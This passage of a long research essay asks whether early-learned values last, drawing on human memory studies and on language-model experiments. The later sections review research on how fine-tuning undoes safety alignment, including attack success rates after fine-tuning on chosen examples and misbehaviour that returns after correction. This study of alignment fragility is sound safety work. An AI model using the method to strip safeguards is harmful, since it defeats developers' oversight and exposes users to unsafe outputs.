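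So early learning helped later learning when it was useful for the new material, and otherwise hindered it. Zevin and Seidenberg expect early learning to last better for the names of faces and objects, which are largely arbitrary, than for reading an alphabet. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan (2006), in *Age of acquisition effects depend on the mapping between representations*, also report evidence from both people and simulations that the effect depends on how arbitrary the mapping is. Reading may still show some effect, though. Monaghan and Ellis (2010) found an advantage for early-learned words in a reading model trained on words introduced gradually, and attribute it to changes in plasticity as learning proceeds.

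In *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson trained a network on all its patterns from the start and found that those it mastered first ended with the lowest error. But the researchers did not choose which patterns came first. The network tended to start by mastering patterns that resembled many others, and these may have ended with lower error just because they were easier, rather than because they were learned early.

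Chang, Monaghan and Welbourne (2019) describe two proposed mechanisms for effects of early experience. One is greater early plasticity, which corresponds to the timing explanation, and the other is later learning that builds on early representations, which corresponds to the depth explanation. Zevin and Seidenberg's results with overlapping word lists are weak evidence against the depth explanation, because later words could build on what the network had learned early, but the early words gained no advantage from this. However, Zevin and Seidenberg measured how well the network knew each word and did not train it to give up the early ones. An early representation that supports many later words could still be the hardest to remove.

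### Turning the learning rate back up

If a low learning rate keeps a network from recovering, raising the rate should help, much as dissolving perineuronal nets restores plasticity in an adult animal. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3 percent every epoch. After 60 epochs of blur, a network starts on the clear photographs with about 16 percent of its original learning rate. Pawlak reproduced the lasting damage, then found that resetting the rate to 0.1 when the photographs became clear removed nearly all of it.

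Resetting the learning rate to a higher value led to better recovery. A reset to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur made the final result worse, because the rate would still have been well above 0.001 under the original schedule.

Achille and colleagues had tried to rule out the learning rate by holding it constant, and they still found a critical period. Early blur can therefore do lasting harm even if the rate doesn't fall during training. But they held the rate at 0.001, which is a fiftieth of their usual starting rate and a level their normal schedule would reach only after about 128 epochs. They therefore tested only a network with low plasticity throughout, and their result could not show what a highly plastic network would do once the blur was gone.

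Pawlak connects the blur effect to loss of plasticity, a wider problem in which a network that has already trained on something learns new material less well than a fresh network would. In his version, the network trained first on only 1,000 clear photographs and then on the full set. It ended up less accurate than a network trained on the full set from the start, and long training on the small set did more harm than long training on blurred photographs. The network had fitted too closely to a few examples, even though the early photographs contained nothing false. Resetting the learning rate eliminated this gap in accuracy.

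Some effects of early training were harder to reverse. When Pawlak blurred only certain categories during early training, the network later mistook objects from the clear categories for objects from the blurred ones. Resetting the learning rate helped less with these errors. They are also easy to miss because overall accuracy can stay high, so a network that appears to have recovered may still make them.

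### A second language for a language model

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models show two effects seen in people after childhood, who have difficulty learning a second language and tend to keep their first even after they stop using it. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on two languages, with 600 million tokens and six epochs for each language. Some models saw both languages from the start, and others finished the first before starting the second. English was always one of the two languages, and the researchers tested it as both the first and the second.

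To imitate a brain that becomes less plastic, they added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for the first language, and used Fisher information to identify those weights. With this penalty, the quantity that training tries to minimise becomes:

error on the second language + λ × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i after training on the first language, θ_i is its current value, F_i is its Fisher information, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

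| Training after the first language | How well the model learned the second | What happened to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Second language only | As well as or slightly better than models that saw both from the start | The model lost almost all of it |
| Both languages mixed | Worse than with the second language alone in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | The model kept it |
| Second language only, with the penalty | Much worse | The model kept part of it |

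Without the penalty, the models showed neither effect seen in humans. Starting the second language late did not make them learn it less well, and learning a language first did not protect it from being forgotten. The models still lost much of their first language when the researchers trained them on each language for 48 epochs instead of six.

With the penalty, both effects appeared together, and the value of λ determined the balance between them. A strong penalty preserved the first language but almost completely prevented the model from learning the second, while a weak one did the reverse. But the penalty may not always have much effect. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026) found that the penalty hardly changed how a tiny model represented sentences internally, though only one model was trained per condition.

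The experiment's main weakness is that Constantinescu and colleagues reset the learning rate when the second language began. They acknowledge that this may have artificially raised the models' plasticity, and Pawlak's results strengthen the concern, because a similar reset nearly eliminated the critical period in his networks. The experiment shows that a language model can learn a second language late if its learning rate is reset, but not what would happen if the rate kept falling.

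### Failing to learn and refusing to forget

A network that learns new things poorly has not necessarily kept the old ones, just as an old man can struggle to learn Spanish while forgetting his schoolboy French. The blur experiments show that a network can fail to learn fine detail, but their final test used clear photographs, so it did not measure how much of the network's skill with blurred ones survived. The patterns that Ellis and Lambon Ralph's network learned early kept their advantage, but the network practised them throughout training. AI researchers mix earlier data into later training in the same way to limit forgetting, and call it replay. Smith and colleagues point out that when such networks stop training on early patterns, later ones can overwrite them.

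The language-model experiment is the most relevant of these studies to values because it tests whether a model keeps what it learned first. The model kept its first language only when the researchers continued training on it or restricted changes to the weights that supported it, so learning it early gave no protection by default. Values may behave differently from languages, because a model can learn German without seeing any text that argues against English. But if a model forgets a whole language when new training merely leaves it out, there is little reason to expect a value to last just because the model learned it first.

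### Is a closing window a law of learning?

Constantinescu and colleagues' models are a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, that any successful learner must become less able to learn a second language once it has learned a first. The researchers suggest that earlier simulations found this decline because their networks were tiny, while a modern language model may have enough spare capacity to learn a second language without interference from the first. Pawlak's reset suggests that even the best-known critical period in networks is largely a product of the training schedule.

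Critical periods can also end for non-biological reasons. Kleinman and colleagues produced a lasting effect at a constant learning rate, and Ellis and Lambon Ralph found that learning itself made units less plastic. Early training can have lasting effects on networks when later updates are small, the early solution leaves little error to correct, or the later material has little in common with the earlier material. These conditions are common, but engineers can change all of them.

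This makes timing an unreliable way to protect a value in a language model. A value learned at the start of pretraining, while the learning rate is high, must survive all the training that follows before the rate falls. The lower rate then protects the value only temporarily, because raising the rate again is standard practice in fine-tuning. A customer who fine-tunes the finished model may therefore make the value easier to change.

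## Amount: how the quantity of original learning affects human memory

If early-learned values last because of the amount of exposure, more repetition should make learning last longer at any age. Psychologists have studied how repetition affects memory since the 1880s, mostly with word lists and school subjects. These are much simpler than values, but researchers can count the lessons and later test what people remember.

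### Savings

In the experiments that Ebbinghaus reports in *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist was his own only subject. He read lists of 16 nonsense syllables between 8 and 64 times each. A day later he relearned them until he could recite them without a mistake, and compared the time this took with the time he needed for new lists. The difference is the savings:

savings = time to learn a new list − time to relearn the old one

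Ebbinghaus took 1,270 seconds to learn a set of six new lists, and each reading of a set the day before cut about 12.7 seconds from that time. Eight readings saved him about 100 seconds, and 64 readings about 810. Every three extra readings on the first day saved him about one on the second.

Savings can also reveal learning that the learner doesn't notice. Lists that Ebbinghaus read only 8 or 16 times looked unfamiliar to him the next day, yet each reading saved him about as much relearning time as each reading of a list he clearly recognised. The man who recovers his scruples soon after leaving a dishonest firm may also have kept learning that he didn't notice.

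With enough repetition, the gains were no longer proportional. Ebbinghaus repeated some 12-syllable lists four times as often as he needed to learn them. Relearning them the next day still took about 35 percent of the original work, although the earlier rule predicted that he would need no further study. If values work the same way, the tenth year of lessons in honesty adds much less than the first. Marta has had 1.8 times as much exposure as Tom, but her honesty need not be close to 1.8 times as strong.

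### Practice beyond perfect recall

Overlearning is study that continues in the same session after a first perfect attempt. The best-known early experiment on it is W. C. F. Krueger's from 1929. *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues, 2005) reports that participants who went through a list of words twice as many times as others remembered it better when Krueger tested them between 1 and 28 days later.

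*Effect of Overlearning on Retention* (Driskell, Willis and Copper, 1992) combined the results of many such experiments. Across 11 studies of cognitive tasks, overlearning improved later performance by an average of 0.753 standard deviations, enough to put the average overlearner ahead of about 77 percent of the people who stopped sooner. The advantage was smaller in studies with longer delays before testing, but those studies also differed in other ways. Nine of the 11 studies tested people only within a week of learning, and none waited longer than four weeks.

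Rohrer and colleagues therefore measured how the advantage of extra practice declines within a single experiment. They taught 130 students which countries ten cities are in, giving some students 5 rounds of practice and others 20. After one week, the students with 20 rounds remembered 70 percent of the countries and those with 5 rounds remembered 31 percent. After nine weeks, the figures were 24 and 17 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

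That is a problem for the simplest version of the volume explanation, in which only the total number of lessons matters. But all the practice took place in one sitting, so the result may not apply to values such as honesty, which people learn over a much longer time.

### School subjects after fifty years

The best human evidence for the volume explanation comes from people who studied something for much longer. In *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested the Spanish reading, vocabulary and grammar of 733 people who had learned the language at school up to 50 years earlier. He also asked how many courses they had taken, what grades they had received and how much they had used Spanish since.

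Bahrick tested people who had studied Spanish in school, most of whom had hardly used it since. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years, then stayed level for up to 30 years before a final decline. After 50 years, they still remembered large parts of what they had learned. Bahrick called this lasting portion the "permastore", and people who had studied more Spanish and earned better grades had more of it. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope suggest that a similar late drop in memory for names and faces may reflect ageing, since the people who showed it were in their late sixties.

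Bahrick's analysis also implied that each piece of Spanish knowledge lasted either less than six years or more than 25. He took this as a sign that knowledge passes into the permastore in a single step while people are still studying. If so, extra lessons would matter a great deal until the knowledge became permanent, and very little afterwards.

These people learned Spanish at school, long after early childhood, so knowledge can last for half a century without an early start. But they were not randomly assigned to take one course or five. Those who continued may have been more talented or more interested, and they also spread their learning over more years.

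Bahrick and Lynda Hall found a similar pattern in a 1991 study of school mathematics, with participants aged 19 to 84. Econlib (2012) describes curves that plot how much algebra the participants still knew against the time since they had studied it. The curve was highest for people who had studied mathematics beyond calculus. Education Week's *Psychologist Examines Retention of Mathematical Knowledge* (1991) reports Bahrick's conclusion that students might remember far more over a lifetime if they learned the subject over a longer period.

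However, the depth explanation predicts the same curves as the volume explanation. A student who takes calculus practices algebra more, and over more years, but she also builds new knowledge on top of it.

### Does more learning slow forgetting?

More study leaves people with more knowledge years later. This could be because extra study slows forgetting, or only because it raises the level from which forgetting starts. In the second case, a heavily taught value would last longer only because it started out stronger. It would fade as quickly as a lightly taught value that started out equally strong.

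Norman Slamecka and Brian McElree concluded in 1983 that extra study increases how much people remember at first but does not slow forgetting. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* (Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues, 2022) describes Slamecka and McElree's experiments. People studied words, word pairs or sentences more or fewer times, then took tests after 30 seconds, one day and five days. Those who studied more scored higher on every test, but both groups forgot about the same number of items between tests.

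Whether that counts as forgetting at the same rate depends on the measure. Suppose two groups study the same words, one heavily and one lightly.

| | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled after heavy study | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Words recalled after light study | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Gap in words | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of day 0 recall left after heavy study | 100% | 75% | 58% | 50% |
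| Share of day 0 recall left after light study | 100% | 63% | 38% | 25% |

Both groups lose six words, so their curves are parallel. But the lightly taught group loses a larger share of what it first recalled, so by that measure it forgets faster. A third scale reverses that result. Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, considers the possibility that recall rises with the square root of a memory's strength. If so, squaring the scores gives the strengths. The heavily taught group then falls from 144 to 36, a loss of 108 units, while the lightly taught group falls from 64 to 4, a loss of only 60. Nobody knows which scale corresponds to what happens in the brain.

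Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, proposed a test that avoids the problem by measuring how long each group takes to fall between the same two scores. In the example, the heavy group needs four days to fall from seven words to six, while the light group passes through both scores within the first day. Rescaling the scores stretches the curves vertically but leaves these times unchanged. Loftus applied the test to Krueger's data and found that, by this measure, more learning does slow forgetting. People who had studied a list for twice as long as they needed took 4.1 days to fall from 4.65 words to 2.05, while those who had studied for one and a half times as long as they needed took 3.0 days.

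Slamecka replied that Loftus was comparing memories of different ages. When the heavy group in the example falls to seven words, its memories are three days old, while the light group's are hours old. If older memories fade more slowly anyway, the extra study may not have caused the heavy group's slower decline.

Wixted argued that the two sides were using "rate of forgetting" to mean different things. He preferred to fit an equation to the whole forgetting curve and see which of its parameters changed with the amount of learning. When he did this with data from another of Slamecka's experiments, more study went with both a higher starting level and slower decay. In 2022 he fitted power functions to data from several studies and again found a lower relative rate of forgetting after more study.

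Other studies support the view that the amount of original learning does not affect how fast people forget. Rivera-Lares and colleagues showed people 36 sentences two, four or six times and found no effect of repetition on the rate of forgetting. Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024), in *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, obtained the same result with short piano melodies. These researchers deliberately count the number of items lost, not the proportion. By this measure, if one person learns eight items and another learns four, and each forgets two, both forgot at the same rate, although one lost 25 percent and the other 50.

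A higher starting level may be enough to make a value last. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) proposes that people recall something only if its strength in memory is above a threshold. Extra study can lift a memory further above that threshold, so it takes longer to fall below it even if it weakens at the usual rate. Similarly, two people who have never taken a bribe look equally honest, but one may be much closer to accepting a bribe than the other. If researchers match learners on a test that everyone passes, the learners' values may therefore still differ in strength.

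### The same lessons over a longer time

Slamecka raised the age of a memory as an objection to Loftus. Adolf Jost had proposed a law about this in 1897, which states that if two associations are equally strong but one is older, the older one will fade more slowly from then on.

Some forgetting curves have this property built in. Suppose the strength of a memory at age t follows a power function:

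strength = a × t^(−b)

Here a depends on how well the person learned the material, and b determines how steeply the curve falls. Each day the memory loses a share b/t of its remaining strength, so a 20-day-old memory loses one-tenth the share that a two-day-old memory does. Because b/t doesn't include a, extra study slows proportional forgetting in this model only if it also lowers b.

Jost's law, applied to values, gives early learning an advantage that none of the three explanations fully covers. By the time Marta is 30, her childhood lessons are very old, and their age alone could help them resist fading, even if her brain was no more plastic at 3 than at 15 and nothing else came to depend on them.

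Starting early also allows more time between lessons. Spreading out the same amount of study can help people remember what they learned for longer, which psychologists call the spacing effect. In *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practice on the Retention of Mathematics*, college students learned to solve one kind of problem. Some then did ten practice problems in one session, and others did the same ten in two sessions a week apart. The groups performed equally well a week later, but after four weeks those who had spread out their practice did far better. In a second experiment, students who did nine problems in one session scored no higher than those who did three, whether they were tested after one week or four.

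So tripling the practice had no effect, while rearranging it had a large one. But a longer gap isn't always better. In *Spacing effects in learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) taught facts to more than 1,350 people, gave everyone the same amount of review after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after that. For any delay before the test, lengthening the gap first improved memory and then gradually made it worse.

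A fair test of whether early-learned values last because of the amount of exposure therefore has to match the schedule of lessons as well as their number. If one child receives 1,000 lessons in honesty between the ages of 3 and 18, and another receives 1,000 between 15 and 18, the first child's learning may last longer because the lessons were further apart. Someone who looked only at the number of lessons would wrongly conclude that the first child benefited from a sensitive period.

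### Disuse and opposition

Most of these experiments measure forgetting through disuse, as does *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines 1,344 results from 457 reports to estimate how skills decline when people stop using them. Values, however, are threatened while they are in use. Marta's colleagues keep giving her reasons to distort the figures, and each time she refuses, she gets more practice at refusing.

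Remembering a lesson is also different from living by it. A lapsed Catholic may still be able to recite the catechism and so get full marks on a memory test. A value has weakened when a person no longer puts it ahead of competing values, which can happen without any forgetting.

In the nearest laboratory equivalent to opposing experience, people first learn to answer a cue, A, with one word, B, and then learn to answer the same cue with another word, C. For Marta, the cue would be a chance to distort the figures, B would be refusing and C would be going along. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, writes that traditional theories treat this kind of competition as central to forgetting. In 1963 Benton Underwood and Geoffrey Keppel inferred from such theories that better-learned material should fade more slowly. The parallel curves of Slamecka and McElree count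 against that prediction, but only for material that people learned and then left alone, because no one in their experiments learned a competing answer.

Bahrick found that ordinary interference did not seem to affect Spanish in the permastore. Bahrick, Hall and colleagues (1994), in *Fifty Years of Language Maintenance and Language Dominance in Bilingual Hispanic Immigrants*, tested 801 Cuban and Mexican immigrants and found no loss of Spanish over 50 years in the United States. English competed with their Spanish, although many of them presumably still spoke Spanish at home. But learning the English word for bread gives nobody a reason to think that the Spanish word is wrong, whereas a dishonest firm gives its staff reasons to think that honesty is naive.

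If values last because of the amount of learning behind them, opposing lessons matter too, and Ebbinghaus's diminishing returns could make them powerful. After 27 years, another lesson in honesty may add little to Marta's value, while her first lessons in distorting figures would each add a lot to the new habit. But under Jost's law, the older value has the advantage once the pressure stops. Suppose she gives in, and her new habit and her old honesty are equally strong on the day she leaves the firm. The habit is newer, so it should fade faster, and her honesty could become dominant again without any new lessons.

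## Amount: how data volume affects resistance to change in language models

Researchers can count every token a language model has seen, so they can state the volume explanation more exactly for models than for people. The explanation also seems to fit the familiar finding that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to give a model the values its developers want, is easy to undo. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which further training on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety.

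In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that further training damages alignment much more than it damages what a model learned in pretraining, because pretraining uses far more text than alignment training. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity, and divide it into two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when developers try to change it. Rebound is an aligned model's quick return to that behaviour when later training works against the alignment.

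### Training as compression

The theory starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. If the model gives a token probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for it, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict several datasets is therefore equivalent to finding one code that compresses all of them.

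Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ some later fine-tuning data that disturb the model. Ji and colleagues treat the model as if it had learned from all three at once. The probability of any piece of text is then an average weighted by the size of each dataset:

p = (|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂ + |D₃| p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Their theorem covers cases where D₃ is much smaller than D₂, and D₂ much smaller than D₁. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to each of the other datasets changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the stiff spring barely stretches while the soft one stretches a lot:

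F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔD_KL(model ‖ Dᵢ)

The size of the dataset corresponds to stiffness. ΔD_KL, the change in how far the model's predictions are from that dataset, corresponds to stretch.

Suppose a model is trained on one trillion tokens of pretraining text and 100 million tokens of alignment data, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. If later fine-tuning worsens its fit to the pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token, its fit to the alignment data should worsen by roughly one bit per token, ignoring a constant factor. Each extra bit halves a token's probability, so a 20-token refusal becomes about a million times less likely, while a 20-token passage of pretraining text becomes only about 0.1 percent less likely. For Olmo 3, the ratio of pretraining to post-training is closer to 130 to 1.

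### What the theorem leaves out

This is the purest form of the volume explanation, because the order of training doesn't affect a pooled average. Order may well matter in practice, though. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models that saw the same amount of misaligned text behaved differently after fine-tuning, depending on how that text was spread over pretraining.

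A few thousand examples can visibly change a model's behaviour, because fine-tuning data come last and usually on their own. But the pooled average, taken literally, would also mean that alignment training hardly works. At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, the alignment data would move each probability only a ten-thousandth of the way from p₁ to p₂.

The theorem also compares two changes without giving the size of either. The equations in its proof do give the sizes, and these give less support to the volume explanation. A fixed amount of new text changes the fit to the alignment data by an amount roughly proportional to |D₃| / |D₁|. The size of the alignment dataset cancels out, so adding alignment data gives no protection. More pretraining makes the change smaller, because the new text is then a smaller share of the pool. These results don't match the idea that a larger alignment dataset should resist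 change better, or that a larger pretraining dataset should pull the model back more strongly.

### Moving forward and moving back

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion weights, on each of three datasets. They saved a copy of the model after each third of the data and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. Training an early copy on a later copy's answers moves it forward, away from pretraining, and training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers moves it back. If the model resists leaving its pretrained behaviour, moving it back should be easier than moving it forward.

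The training loss, or average prediction error, was lower for moving back than for moving forward in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied a lot. In one comparison with the 8-billion-weight model, the loss was 0.227 for moving back and 0.323 for moving forward. In another, with the 7-billion-weight model, the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

The gap could have other causes. An early copy's answers may be more predictable, and a late copy has had more practice with that kind of data. Either would lower the loss without a pull towards pretraining. The experiment also didn't vary the amount of pretraining data, so even if the pull is real, the results can't show that data volume causes it.

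### More training, faster reversal

The rebound experiments varied the amount of fine-tuning data. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers to users' questions in the other.

A few negative examples made scores drop steeply, and the decline then levelled off. Models that had seen more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The researchers again found a rebound when they ran the film-review task with negative reviews first, so the models were not simply drawn towards negative behaviour.

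Ji and colleagues interpret this to mean that more positive training takes a model further from its pretrained behaviour, which strengthens the pull back towards it. That could explain why the positive behaviour fell faster, but not why it ended lower, because a pull towards pretrained behaviour should bring all the models back to about the same place. Perhaps a model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews had become better at learning from reviews in general, including unfavourable ones. Whatever the reason, ten times as much positive training made the behaviour stronger at first but not more durable.

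Putting value-related text into pretraining may not make models more resistant to change either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that this improved models' behaviour at first but gave no meaningful resistance to later fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples.

Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining by using TinyLlama, a small open model whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from different points in training. They repeated the reversal experiment on checkpoints from 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. With more pretraining, the first drop was faster and the later decline was slower. Checkpoints from 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same trend.

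This looks like a pull that grows with the amount of pretraining, but later checkpoints are also more capable, and their learning rates have usually fallen further. To isolate the effect of volume, researchers would need separate training runs of different lengths, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that longer pretraining made some models' abilities easier to damage, the opposite of what we would expect if data volume protects what a model learns. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version,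 by up to 3 percent on a test of instruction following and about 2 percent on several standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It performed about as well as a model pretrained on half as much text.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a version with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion training tokens.

To find the cause, researchers trained much smaller models from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run, so all the models finished at the same rate. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more pretraining a model had received, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Early in pretraining, a model improves faster than it becomes fragile. Later, it can become fragile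 faster than it improves, so that further pretraining leaves it worse off after fine-tuning.

A simple linear network shows how this can happen. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. When it learns feature n, its error after noise changes by about:

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

Here σₙ is the strength of the feature, d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Learning the feature reduces error by σₙ², but noise can then corrupt it, which adds 2dγ²σₙ to the error. If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, then 2dγ² is 0.5, so learning the feature lowers the noisy network's error when σₙ is above 0.5 and raises it when σₙ is below 0.5.

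These results suggest another explanation for the TinyLlama experiment. If longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, its alignment will also be easier to damage, even if nothing pulls the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. The later decline could then slow because little alignment is left to lose.

### Tokens or learning rate?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, think the main cause of this fragility is the falling learning rate. They focus on sharpness, which measures how steeply a model's error rises when its weights change. At a learning rate of η, basic gradient descent cannot settle where sharpness is much above 2/η, because each step overshoots. Halving the rate therefore lets the model settle where sharpness is twice as high, and a later change to the weights does more harm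 there.

SmolLM3's developers held the learning rate steady for much of pretraining before lowering it. While the rate was steady, the model's sharpness stayed flat even as it saw more tokens. When the rate fell, sharpness rose steeply, and the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This pattern is hard to explain by data volume alone, although the evidence is correlational.

Springer and colleagues' small models became more sensitive when trained on more tokens, even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so their experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of low rates from the effect of more data either.

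The low learning rate late in pretraining protects early-learned values. If Rofin and colleagues are right, it also leaves the finished model sharper (small changes to its weights increase its loss more), so later fine-tuning may damage those values more.

The damage also depends on how the new training begins. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints while moving gradually from the old training objective to the new one:

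loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

They raised α from 0 to 1 over the first part of fine-tuning. With the usual abrupt switch, checkpoints with more pretraining did worse. With the gradual switch, or with replay throughout, performance stayed level or improved with more pretraining. On one of the two fine-tuning datasets, the last checkpoint gave the best result. Long pretraining therefore need not make a model fragile in use, but whoever fine-tunes it has to protect what it learned before.

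### What else affects the rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested elasticity directly. They trained models towards safe behaviour for different lengths of time and then trained them on unsafe answers. The models quickly returned to their starting level of safety, however long the first stage was. This differs from Ji and colleagues' finding that more training leads to a faster fall, but in both studies extra alignment training did not make alignment last. Models that Huang and colleagues first trained to misbehave also returned to normal within a few steps of training on good answers.

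Their explanation of rebound depends on how varied the model's answers are. In the simplest version of their equations, where the model answers with a single token, the pull away from aligned behaviour is proportional to:

π₊ × Σ qᵢ²

π₊ is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer at all, and qᵢ is the share of those answers that take form i. If the model always refuses in the same way, the sum is 1. If it uses ten different refusals equally often, the sum is 0.1 and the pull is ten times weaker. The amount of pretraining data does not appear in the formula.

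Huang and colleagues tested this by pairing the same dangerous requests with four sets of safe answers. One set repeated a single refusal, one used ten stock refusals, one had answers written individually by another model, and one rewrote those answers in ten styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on the less varied sets lost their safety faster, even when the second stage of training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The sets contained equal numbers of examples but probably not equal numbers of tokens, because the stock refusals were only one sentence long.

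The content of the later training also matters. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on sets of 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in different ways from the same collection of 15,000. They ranked the examples by gradient, a measure of how strongly each one changes the model's weights. After fine-tuning, they counted how often attempts to get dangerous answers succeeded.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Successful attacks, Qwen-2.5-7B | Successful attacks, LLaMA-3.1-8B |
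|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Closest to the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients also left the models' predictions closest to those of the original pretrained models, as elasticity predicts. But the number of examples was the same each time, so the amount of new data cannot explain the differences. Many of the most damaging examples were harmless questions with very short answers, which conflicted with the models' tendency to give long answers.

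More alignment training does seem to have one lasting effect. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety scores had fallen back to their starting level and measured how well they still predicted the safe answers from the safety training. Gemma-2-2B gave those answers an average probability per token of about 25 percent before any safety training, 32 percent after 128 steps and a full reversal, and 35 percent after 1,024 steps and a full reversal. Part of the first increase may come from the reversal training, which the original model never had. But models with more safety training also became safe again faster when the researchers repeated that training.

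Ebbinghaus found similar savings, also with diminishing returns, when he relearned lists he no longer recognised. In the model experiments, more exposure made lost behaviour easier to recover but did not stop the model from losing it. The same was true of bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained models to misbehave and then corrected them. The corrected models looked normal, but a few more steps of harmful training brought the misbehaviour back.

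## Foundations: attachment and central beliefs as supports for later learning

Biologists, philosophers and psychologists have each proposed versions of the depth explanation, that early learning lasts because later learning relies on it. The version with the most human data is about what infants learn to expect from their caregivers.

### Why a foundation might resist change

Wimsatt's idea of generative entrenchment comes from evolutionary biology. A mutation that alters an early step in an embryo's development also disturbs the later steps that depend on it, often fatally. Less depends on late steps, so they can evolve more freely. Wimsatt (2006), in *Generative entrenchment and an evolutionary developmental biology for culture*, extends this reasoning to growing up in a culture, where people learn many skills in sequence, with later ones depending on earlier ones.

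Evolution preserves foundations because animals with damaged ones die, but nothing comparable happens inside Marta's head. If she gave up honesty, she might lose her friends and her job, but those losses would come too late to stop her. Entrenchment makes a change disruptive, but people do make disruptive changes, so it would make her honesty last only if she foresaw the disruption or if the habits and beliefs that rest on honesty led her back to it.

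The philosopher W. V. Quine described something like the first possibility in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a connected whole. When an observation contradicts them, we could restore consistency in many ways, and we tend to choose the revision that changes our other beliefs least. A man who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, then walks down it and finds none, gives up that belief and keeps his belief in physical objects.

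In *Beliefs, Attitudes and Values* (1968), the social psychologist Milton Rokeach called a belief central if it has many connections to other beliefs. He expected central beliefs to resist change more than others, and to have wider effects on other beliefs when they do change. Evidence of these wider effects is not evidence that central beliefs resist change.

Rokeach had already studied what happens when very central beliefs are challenged. In 1959 he brought together three patients at a hospital in Ypsilanti, Michigan, each of whom believed he was Christ, and arranged regular meetings between them for two years. The men largely kept their beliefs and explained away each other's claims, for example by deciding that the others were mental patients. They protected the central belief by adjusting other beliefs, much as Quine's account would suggest. But delusions resist evidence by definition,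 so we can't learn much about ordinary values from these men.

### What an infant learns to expect

The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby thought that infants form internal working models, which are learned expectations about how others will respond to them and whether they deserve care. According to the University of Illinois overview *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, children whose caregivers respond reliably come to believe that other people will be there for them too. This belief then affects which relationships they look for and how they see the people they meet, as they seek relationships that fit it.

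In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) describe three ways in which people's dispositions shape their later experience. People choose company that suits them, interpret similar situations in habitual ways, and provoke reactions that confirm what they already think. Suppose a man who expects rejection messages a friend and gets no answer. He takes the silence as a snub and is cold when the friend finally writes. The friend then writes less often, and the man concludes that he was right.

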